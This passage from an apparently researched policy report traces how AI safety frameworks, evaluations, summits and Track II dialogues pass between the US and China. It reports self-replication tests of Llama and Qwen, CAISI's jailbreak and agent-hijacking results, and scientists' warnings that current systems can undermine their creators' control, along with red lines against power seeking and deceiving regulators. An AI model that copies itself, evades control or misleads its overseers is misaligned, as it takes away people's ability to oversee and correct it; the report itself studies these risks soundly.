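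Z.AI employees then co-wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI. It advises developers in general, so it only partly substitutes for the company policy that Zhipu promised in Seoul. It does, however, adopt a testing method from the United States. Because users can retrain an open model, Tse and colleagues advise developers to retrain it for harmful tasks themselves before release and measure how dangerous it becomes. They cite OpenAI researchers who did this in 2025 for biology and cyberattacks. Stephen Casper, whose papers on such tests they also cite, gave feedback on the framework.

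Staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which gives similar advice. It calls for dangerous-capability tests and preset thresholds before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Two of the European researchers behind the Campos proposal, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also contributed. The text does not represent any contributor's position, so it does not commit the companies to anything.

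### A place in China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, have proposed a way to make frontier safety frameworks compulsory in China. Their paper, first circulated in November 2025, starts from Chinese leaders' existing concern about AI emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

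Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing for a disaster, watching for signs that one is coming, responding when it strikes and rebuilding afterwards. Under the proposal, a developer's thresholds and planned safeguards would be part of preparing. Regular dangerous-capability tests would be part of watching for warning signs, as seismic monitoring is for earthquakes. Responding and rebuilding would need different measures, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model and investigating after an incident.

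The legal change would be fairly small. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents that companies already file with the CAC. They would also add catastrophic-risk tests to the existing checks on 31 risks. The policy would have to name several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the safeguards that each would trigger. Regulators could use the Shanghai laboratory's tests to check for catastrophic risks.

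The paper deliberately adapts a format from American companies to China by describing it in the language of Chinese disaster planning and tying it to the filing system. It also cites similar requirements in California, New York and the EU as a sign that governments are independently reaching the same conclusions. But it says that company frameworks informed all three sets of rules, which weakens that evidence. This is another example of Galton's problem, since several laws that look like separate discoveries have a common source.

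The paper cites TC260's February 2024 sentence on self-replication and weapons as a basis for new tests, but TC260 deleted that sentence from the next draft. Well-defined tests would answer the committee's objection if it deleted the sentence because companies could not verify compliance, but not if it wanted to keep distant risks out of the filing process. The paper also acknowledges that companies checking themselves might under-report problems, while government tests could become rigid. It was still only a proposal when it was presented in June 2026.

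### Self-replication, there and back

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and run there without help would be hard to switch off. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested an early version of GPT-4 for this ability before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and found that the early version lacked it. Within a year, self-replication had appeared in TC260's requirements. It was also among the red lines in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing.

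In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves. They noted that OpenAI and Google had rated their own models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication, and said they were following the two companies' methods. They reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 created working copies of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90%. The researchers openly credited a foreign method and used it to challenge the American companies' reassuring assessments.

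How alarming the result was depends on what counts as replication. Copying files in an experimental environment is much easier than obtaining new computers, paying for them and avoiding detection. Britain's AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in April 2025 and concluded that models could manage many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat.

The Shanghai laboratory's definition, published that July, requires a complete working copy on other machines, made without human supervision. Most models stayed in the green zone by that standard. By then a Chinese laboratory was testing American models for this danger and publishing the results in English. American evaluators had been among the first to measure it. Clark's comments show that someone at an American developer read the results, but not that Anthropic changed its tests in response.

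### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government also tests Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks to measure performance, cost, security and political bias. When CAISI applied a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on this DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

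Most of this testing differs from what the Shanghai laboratory did. CAISI's security tests measure how easily someone can misuse or hijack a model, while dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm the model could help cause. A weak model might fail the security tests and still be harmless. The two kinds of test are most useful together, because poor safeguards matter more as a model becomes more capable.

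The presentation of the evaluation was more contentious than its numbers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified open models, called it a political attack presented as science and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware. That objection does not weaken the 94% figure, which concerns safeguards. It is stronger against officials' use of the result, because a jailbreak score does not show whether a model spies on its users.

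Publishing such scores may do little to spread the method. In their open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues discuss how jailbreaks could make DeepSeek's R1 model easier to misuse, but they cite DeepSeek's own article in *Nature* rather than the figures CAISI had published on the subject a year earlier. Elsewhere they cite a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release, so they were not avoiding American government sources. One citation is weak evidence, but it would make sense for Chinese authors to prefer a company's account of its own model to a rival government's verdict on it.

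Chinese laboratories have no single American method to copy. Asia Society lists nine US bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, including CAISI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. Britain's Inspect spread further because it is a tool for running tests. The Shanghai laboratory could download it and test both Chinese and American models itself, without accepting anyone else's conclusions about DeepSeek.

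## What part do summits and third countries play?

Inspect, the testing software the Shanghai laboratory downloaded, came from a British government institute. Several other safety ideas that people think of as American reached China through a third country or an international meeting. For example, Anthropic and METR developed one of the first company safety frameworks, but Zhipu made its promise by signing a common text from the Seoul summit.

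### Four summits

Between 2023 and 2026, the two governments took the same position at some international meetings and opposite positions at others.

| Date | Place and result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England: declaration on frontier AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul: pledge to develop a network of AI safety institutes | Signed | Attended the summit but did not join the pledge |
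| February 2025 | Paris: statement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | Refused to sign, as did Britain | Signed |
| February 2026 | New Delhi: declaration on AI's impact | Signed | Signed |
| February 2026 | UN General Assembly: scientific panel on AI | Objected | Two Chinese members |
| July 2026 | Shanghai: World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founding member |

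Britain focused the Bletchley summit on severe risks from the most capable models and invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, and the other members were academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The signatories of the summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI.

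The Chinese delegation was already familiar with that worry. China's science ministry had called in 2021 for AI to stay under human control, and Chinese scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023. But Britain and the United States both used the summit to announce a new type of organisation, a government institute for AI safety, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether a language model could help a novice launch a cyberattack.

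Chinese representatives also went to Seoul, but China was not among the governments that promised to link their AI safety institutes. When the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals, but China missed this part of the summit process, in which governments compared test methods. Bureaucratic delay in Beijing, exclusion by the organisers, or fear of an embarrassing refusal could each explain China's absence, but DigiChina could not establish which did.

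By the Paris summit, the American position had changed. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that 58 countries backed the statement that the United States and Britain rejected. At a side event, Chinese experts launched CnAISDA as their counterpart to the institutes announced at Bletchley. So an idea the United States had helped introduce was gaining support in China while the new American administration was losing interest in it.

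The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, along with Iran and Russia. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 88 countries and international organisations, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley. MeriTalk lists seven "pillars" in the declaration, of which only one is about secure and trusted AI, while the others include economic growth, science and training. The signatories made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Because the text requires so little of governments, the two signatures are weak evidence that either country learned anything from the other.

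### Reports that both countries read

After Bletchley, Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Chinese researchers helped write it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was a senior adviser. The second edition came out in February 2026 with more than 100 contributing experts. Within three weeks, two researchers at Fudan University published a summary, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026).

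The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning wider effects on society. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion organised by the Brookings Institution and a European think tank. Participants, who were anonymous under the discussion's rules, said that these three categories appear in Chinese AI law, but the summary doesn't name a law.

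TC260's safety framework, which is guidance rather than law, may be the best place to look for the influence of Bengio's report. The framework separates risks in the technology from risks in how it is used, which roughly matches the report's categories of malfunctions and malicious use. Version 2.0 added wider social effects, the report's third category. The report's interim edition used all three categories in May 2024, four months before version 1.0 of the framework, so TC260 could have drawn on it. But the categories are very broad, so TC260 may have arrived at them independently, and it did not credit the report.

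The reporting rules in California's 2025 law on frontier AI also draw partly on the report, according to Tanner and colleagues. If a Chinese document and the California law list similar risks, both may have taken them from this report, which Britain commissioned and a Canadian led.

Singapore has also acted as a go-between. In April 2025, it hosted a conference that included researchers from leading American AI companies and from Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities builds on Bengio's report and lists research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It highlights the problems on which rival countries would gain from sharing their work. Attendance shows that the two research communities were in contact, but a Chinese laboratory that later worked on one of these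 problems might have chosen it without the conference.

Singapore's work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is more practical. Singer and colleagues report that the two have collaborated on red-teaming. An American institute would find this harder, because the US government put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025. Chinese evaluators could learn methods used in the United States through such work, without dealing with Americans.

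The United Nations has the widest membership and so far the least technical role. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Concordia AI notes that both lean towards applying AI and building countries' capacity. The United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence".

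Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, so he has led both international reviews. In July, the panel presented its first report to a UN dialogue in Geneva that was open to all 193 member states. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The lack of recommendations may make the report easier for both governments to use, but it leaves officials without a rule or test to copy.

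### Foreign scientists in Shanghai

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai since 2018, brings foreign experts to China. According to AI Frontiers, it was almost exclusively domestic before 2025, though Bengio discussed safety testing with Chinese specialists at a forum there in 2024.

In July 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, China's 24-member top leadership body. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts of the meetings mention only safety in general. At the conference, the head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu could have taken that concern from several sources, including Chinese ones.

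Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) for the first time in 2026. One leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA is the best-documented case of an idea reaching China through summits. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

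The British and American institutes were new government bodies that tested developers' models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, did research, and dealt with counterparts abroad. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

Four well-connected Chinese experts helped build a counterpart. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had both joined Western scientists in signing warnings about extreme risks. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a centre at Tsinghua University that has long held talks with American think tanks. Zeng Yi had briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

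The first public sign of interest in a Chinese safety institute came in June 2024, during a panel at BAAI's annual conference. Comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist who works in the United States, led several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for the idea. In July, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". They did not mention an institute, but some people took the goal as encouragement to create one.

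Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA appeared in Paris the following February, under the same name in Chinese.

The network's eight members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues attribute the network structure mainly to domestic politics. A single agency would have forced the government to choose among institutions that all claimed expertise. It might also have led to binding tests for Chinese developers when leaders wanted faster growth. Paul Triolo adds, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that Beijing often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology among overlapping institutions, as it has with semiconductors.

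The network form probably did not come from Canada, France or India, although they also built their institutes from existing organisations. Zeng's September slide shows that Chinese experts were already considering a network before Canada launched its institute in November 2024 and France and India announced theirs in January 2025. This holds even if the slide referred to one of the rival bids.

CnAISDA can speak for China abroad, bring foreign and Chinese evaluators together, and advise the government, but it cannot make a company hand over a model. In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Its members CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory test models, but they did so before they joined. Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand unreleased models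 from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Applying the five tests to CnAISDA

CnAISDA clearly meets the timing test, since Britain and the United States announced their institutes seven months before the BAAI panel and fifteen months before the Paris launch. There was also plenty of contact. Chinese academics were at Bletchley when the two governments made their announcements, Chinese experts attended part of the San Francisco meeting, and the British institute had approached Chinese organisations.

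In a document for the Paris launch, CnAISDA's founders described foreign institutes as working on "evaluation, research, and standard setting". Singer and colleagues think this description largely parallels the functions Britain first set out. But the terms are general and CnAISDA itself does little of this work, so the resemblance is only partial.

The acknowledgement is unusually explicit. An official list of Paris side events called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and Fu made the same comparison in a newspaper article. China stood to gain from the label, since only countries with an institute could expect to join the international network. But that motive is evidence of foreign influence, because the label would have been useless if other countries had not already founded institutes.

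Chinese experts borrowed the idea for the organisation from Britain at least as much as from the United States. Its website is only in English, and its main purpose is to talk to foreign safety institutes. Independent invention is a plausible explanation for much of its members' safety research, and the party's July 2024 goal might have led to some kind of domestic regulator, but neither explains an organisation focused on foreign institutes.

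In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this is emulation. The founders took the idea of a national body for severe AI risks and designed a different organisation around it, leaving out government testing. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. That would make the government's support closer to imitation than to learning, although Yao and Zeng seem to have wanted an institute because they feared the risks.

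Singer and colleagues also conclude that safety ideas can spread between political systems without formal international institutions, but their own account suggests that formal meetings helped a great deal. The Chinese experts found a model at Bletchley, used exclusion from the network as an argument for copying it, and announced the result in Paris.

### CnAISDA since its launch

In July 2025, CnAISDA organised the first main session at WAIC devoted explicitly to AI safety. Huo Fupeng, an official from China's main economic planning agency, said there that CnAISDA's members had founded it "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

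A year later, on July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of British, American, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao described Tsinghua's progress in automating tests of frontier models, and the group discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. The institute reported no agreement or joint test.

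Two of the leaders named on CnAISDA's website also help lead a working group on AI safety that TC260 created in March 2026. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory became its chair, and Wei Kai of CAICT became one of its vice-chairs. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring international recognition of test results, a subject CnAISDA took up in July. Unlike CnAISDA, TC260 can write such an idea into a Chinese standard.

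Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the global AI organisation China was planning would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. So far the two have done different jobs. That organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries, and CnAISDA held its evening meeting two days after WAICO's founders signed their agreement. Neither fills the gap in testing, and Asia Society found in July 2026 that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

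### Shared wording and shared practice

In the summer of 2026, the two governments backed different organisations. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the UN dialogue in Geneva, where the adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States gave more attention to Pax Silica, its own partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after a June summit. In July, 29 countries founded WAICO in Shanghai, none of them a major Western democracy.

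Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and its president attended the Shanghai conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The governments disagree more about who should lead than about AI's benefits. Both groups promote wider use of AI, and neither focuses mainly on testing for dangerous capabilities. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments put building capacity first, while most other stakeholder groups put safety first.

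Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that international forums were converging on a common list of risks. Sceptics can argue that the countries agree on little beyond that list. Some of the same participants called WAICO an exercise in optics and found the talk in Geneva abstract. The organisers of WAIC in 2025 released an action plan calling for shared platforms and mutually recognised safety tests, but Concordia AI could not identify any agency responsible for carrying it out. Chinese companies had also still not kept their Seoul promises in late 2025, which supports the sceptics' view.

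Alvin Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, formed a similar impression of Chinese regulators. Graylin's contacts said that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and that Chinese developers mostly treated it as a compliance matter. Triolo, writing in the same publication, was more impressed by Chinese evaluators' progress. Both can be right, because Graylin described regulators and companies, while Triolo looked mainly at the laboratories and institutes that run the tests.

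The work of those evaluators is the main evidence that practices can cross borders as well as wording. The Shanghai laboratory ran British software, and BAAI tested models with Singapore. In both cases, specialists had a specific tool or task to work on and did not need broader agreement between their governments. The summits probably helped by making severe risks a respectable subject in China, but no declaration required either project.

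Common wording can still be useful if it is precise. Graylin reports a proposal from a session in Shanghai for countries to keep their own laws but share a vocabulary for AI incidents, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries. American and Chinese officials using such a vocabulary would have to classify the same event in the same way, which requires much more agreement than signing the New Delhi declaration.

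## What do unofficial dialogues pass on?

American and Chinese experts were working on a vocabulary for dangerous AI years before anyone in Shanghai proposed one for AI incidents. The Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held private talks on AI and national security since October 2019. These are Track II talks, in which nobody speaks for a government. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

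### How a Track II meeting works

A think tank or university in each country usually chooses that country's delegates, and a foundation pays. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which take place in neutral countries. Most delegates are academics, retired officers or former officials. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels, and notes that a few important members prefer not to be identified.

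The two teams published nothing about their talks for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, says in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that privacy reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations helped build trust. Other organisers use the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Some groups publish what they agree on. An off-the-record dialogue on the digital economy ended its eighth round in Beijing with a joint document, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

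Officials hear about the results mostly through people they already know. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a separate series of dialogues on military AI. Before the May 2024 meeting, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and was due to meet them again afterwards. One member, a former senior official who spoke anonymously, said participants could also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

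Track 1.5 talks shorten this route by including officials. In August 2026, the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society hosted about 40 people in Beijing for the third meeting of one such series. Feng (2026) reports in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* that AI was on a broad agenda that also covered trade and political trust. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Feng that participants can take workable proposals back to "decision-making departments".

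### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a fear of an arms race. Meserole worried that each country would see the other investing in military AI, assume the worst and invest more. After a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about holding regular talks. The teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The 14th round, held in Munich in February 2026, drew more than 40 people and dealt with loss of control and the misuse of AI by non-state groups.

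Meserole thinks some of the most useful documents were early memos in which each team described how AI systems fail. In such an exchange, each side learns what the other already knows rather than borrowing a rule or a test. If American officers believe that China's military doesn't understand these failures, they may expect it to rush unsafe weapons into service and feel pressure to do the same. A memo showing that Chinese experts know about the problems weakens the case for rushing, although it can't show that Chinese commanders agree with those experts.

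The two sides also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident, without specifying which country it belongs to. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese have played on the same team. Sometimes the Chinese side writes the scenario, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed which dangers it feared most.

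The group that met in Thailand used a similar exercise, in which an AI weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" by mistake. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless Green-Land could show how it had tested the weapon. The anonymous American said this persuaded the Chinese delegates that they couldn't just discuss principles, and the group went on to draft guidelines for testing weapons and investigating accidents. If so, the Americans passed on a way of working, but this account comes only from the American side. The discussions could also go badly, as when a Chinese official suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75% safety level would be enough.

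### Two glossaries

The main public result of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks is a pair of glossaries, one by each team. The teams chose not to negotiate common definitions. Xiao Qian of CISS said the teams were encouraged by the five main nuclear powers, which had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussions. By early 2024, the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and the two teams had worked through 25 together.

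Brookings published the American version, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on August 30, 2024. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more on January 20, 2026. The last was probably "loss of control", because the Chinese team had published a report on that term three weeks earlier.

Both versions include autonomous weapons. The Americans use the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that classes such weapons as acceptable or unacceptable. An unacceptable weapon has five traits: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways people cannot predict.

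Suppose a drone picks its own targets but has an off switch. It is an autonomous weapon in the American glossary, but it lacks one of the five traits listed in the Chinese glossary. If a Chinese delegate supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, an American might wrongly assume that the ban would cover the drone. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part in the other series, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" on such weapons until they wrote down their definitions.

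The definitions of loss of control differ too. For the Americans, it means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the law professor Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature had no established definition. He proposes that loss of control occurs when a system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A warehouse robot that kept stacking boxes in the wrong place, but that a worker could easily switch off, would meet Li's definition but not the American one.

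Li also counts terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear or biological weapons as a loss of control, in this case over knowledge. American writers would normally call this misuse. An American official receiving a Chinese warning about a "loss of control" would therefore need to ask whether a machine had escaped its operators or a person had obtained dangerous information.

Li took both the passage on weapons and a description of power-seeking AI from TC260's safety framework. In this case, ideas moved from an official Chinese document into the unofficial talks. The same may have happened with risk levels. TC260 introduced its five levels in September 2025, and two months later the Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent much of their 13th round, in Dubai, on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers.

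### The Beijing red lines and the Shanghai statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023, deal with the most advanced AI in general and involve more computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were among the first to sign an IDAIS statement urging leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The statement appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

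The second meeting took place in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Its participants proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication or improvement:** an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** it should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
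- **Weapons:** it should not make people substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** it should not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** it should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

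The signatories wanted developers to prove that their models would not cross these lines, and wanted each country to open its market only to countries with matching rules. But whoever runs the tests would have to interpret words such as "unduly" and "substantially", and the scientists acknowledged that suitable methods still had to be developed. Most of the lines also concern what a system can do, so a model could cross one in a laboratory without causing harm, as Fudan University's self-replication tests suggested nine months later.

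At the third meeting, held at the Berggruen Institute's house in Venice, participants added that developers must demonstrate to authorities in their own countries that their systems will not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. This procedure gave national regulators a role before any international body existed.

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists warned that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They had previously described the danger as mostly in the future. According to Concordia AI, they called for safety assurances from developers, red lines for AI behaviour that other countries can verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan, scientists from the Shanghai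 AI Laboratory, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the US-based Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, also signed.

### Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum

Two small organisations handle much of the communication between these meetings and the rest of the field. One of them, Concordia AI, is a Beijing social enterprise that translates and summarises Chinese policy for English readers and brings foreign experts to Chinese audiences. At its 2024 forum in Shanghai, a city official cited the Bletchley declaration and promised to explore testing for large models. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, called for international red lines at the Seoul summit and signed the Shanghai statement.

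Concordia AI therefore reports on events that it takes part in. Foreigners who don't read Chinese rely heavily on its newsletter, and it has an interest in showing that exchange matters. Its reports are fairly cautious, though. For example, it expressed doubts about the 2025 Shanghai action plan.

The Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, was a project of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI when it hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account does not name the officials or mention any promise from them.

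Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises unofficial dialogues, led a team that compared American and Chinese documents. He and Hu Naying of CAICT, the Chinese state academy that tests models, are both listed as participants in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). People from a dialogue organiser and a Chinese testing body were therefore in contact on technical questions, though the list does not show what either learned.

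Several of the field's intermediaries once worked at or with the same British institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Fynn Heide was a researcher there in 2023 and co-wrote a guide for organisers of safety dialogues, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). Heide then co-founded the Safe AI Forum. Tse is a former GovAI affiliate, according to Yaqi Li's student essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Another GovAI researcher, Jade Leung, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. On the American side, Meserole left Brookings and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body.

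These careers help explain why people in Beijing, London and Washington often use the same terms. They also make agreement harder to interpret, a version of Galton's problem. If Concordia AI and a British evaluator describe a risk in the same way, they may have learned the description in the same place rather than reached it independently. None of these moves took a participant to an American or Chinese regulator.

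### Red lines in later documents

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is confident that Track II statements such as the one from Beijing have informed later official negotiations (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). One way to check this is to look for the scientists' proposals in official documents.

Chinese regulators mentioned most of the red lines before the scientists did. In February 2024, TC260's sentence on longer-term risks touched on all of them except power seeking. The scientists met in Beijing the following month, so their statement cannot have been the source. The first IDAIS meeting could have been the source, but Biden's executive order and the Bletchley declaration are at least as likely.

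TC260's September 2024 proposal to register the most powerful AI systems is a better match. Six months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had called for countries to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Both proposals tie registration to thresholds for capability as well as computing power, so the Beijing statement is closer to TC260's wording than Biden's order was. Xue Lan, who advises the science ministry, attended the scientists' meeting, and the scientists had also met senior officials. But China was already registering algorithms, and TC260 named no source, so the scientists' influence is plausible but unproven.

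The red lines had a clearer effect on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025, which covers many of the same subjects. Tse, whose organisation co-wrote the framework, and scientists from the laboratory signed the IDAIS statement the same week the framework came out. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had first proposed red and yellow lines for AI at a conference in Shanghai four months after the Beijing meeting. The framework takes much of its method from American companies' policies, but IDAIS is a likely source of the idea of a common set of lines that no developer should cross.

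In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known public mention of the risk, but doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, because party writers were using "human control" in a wider sense that includes protecting human judgment. Years of unofficial discussion may have made the phrase about losing control familiar to Chinese leaders, but TC260's frameworks could also have done so.

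There is less evidence that the dialogues influenced American policy. NIST's guide to generative AI risks came out four months after the Beijing meeting but left out loss of control. Biden's order came out before the red lines, so they could not have influenced it.

### Who credits the talks?

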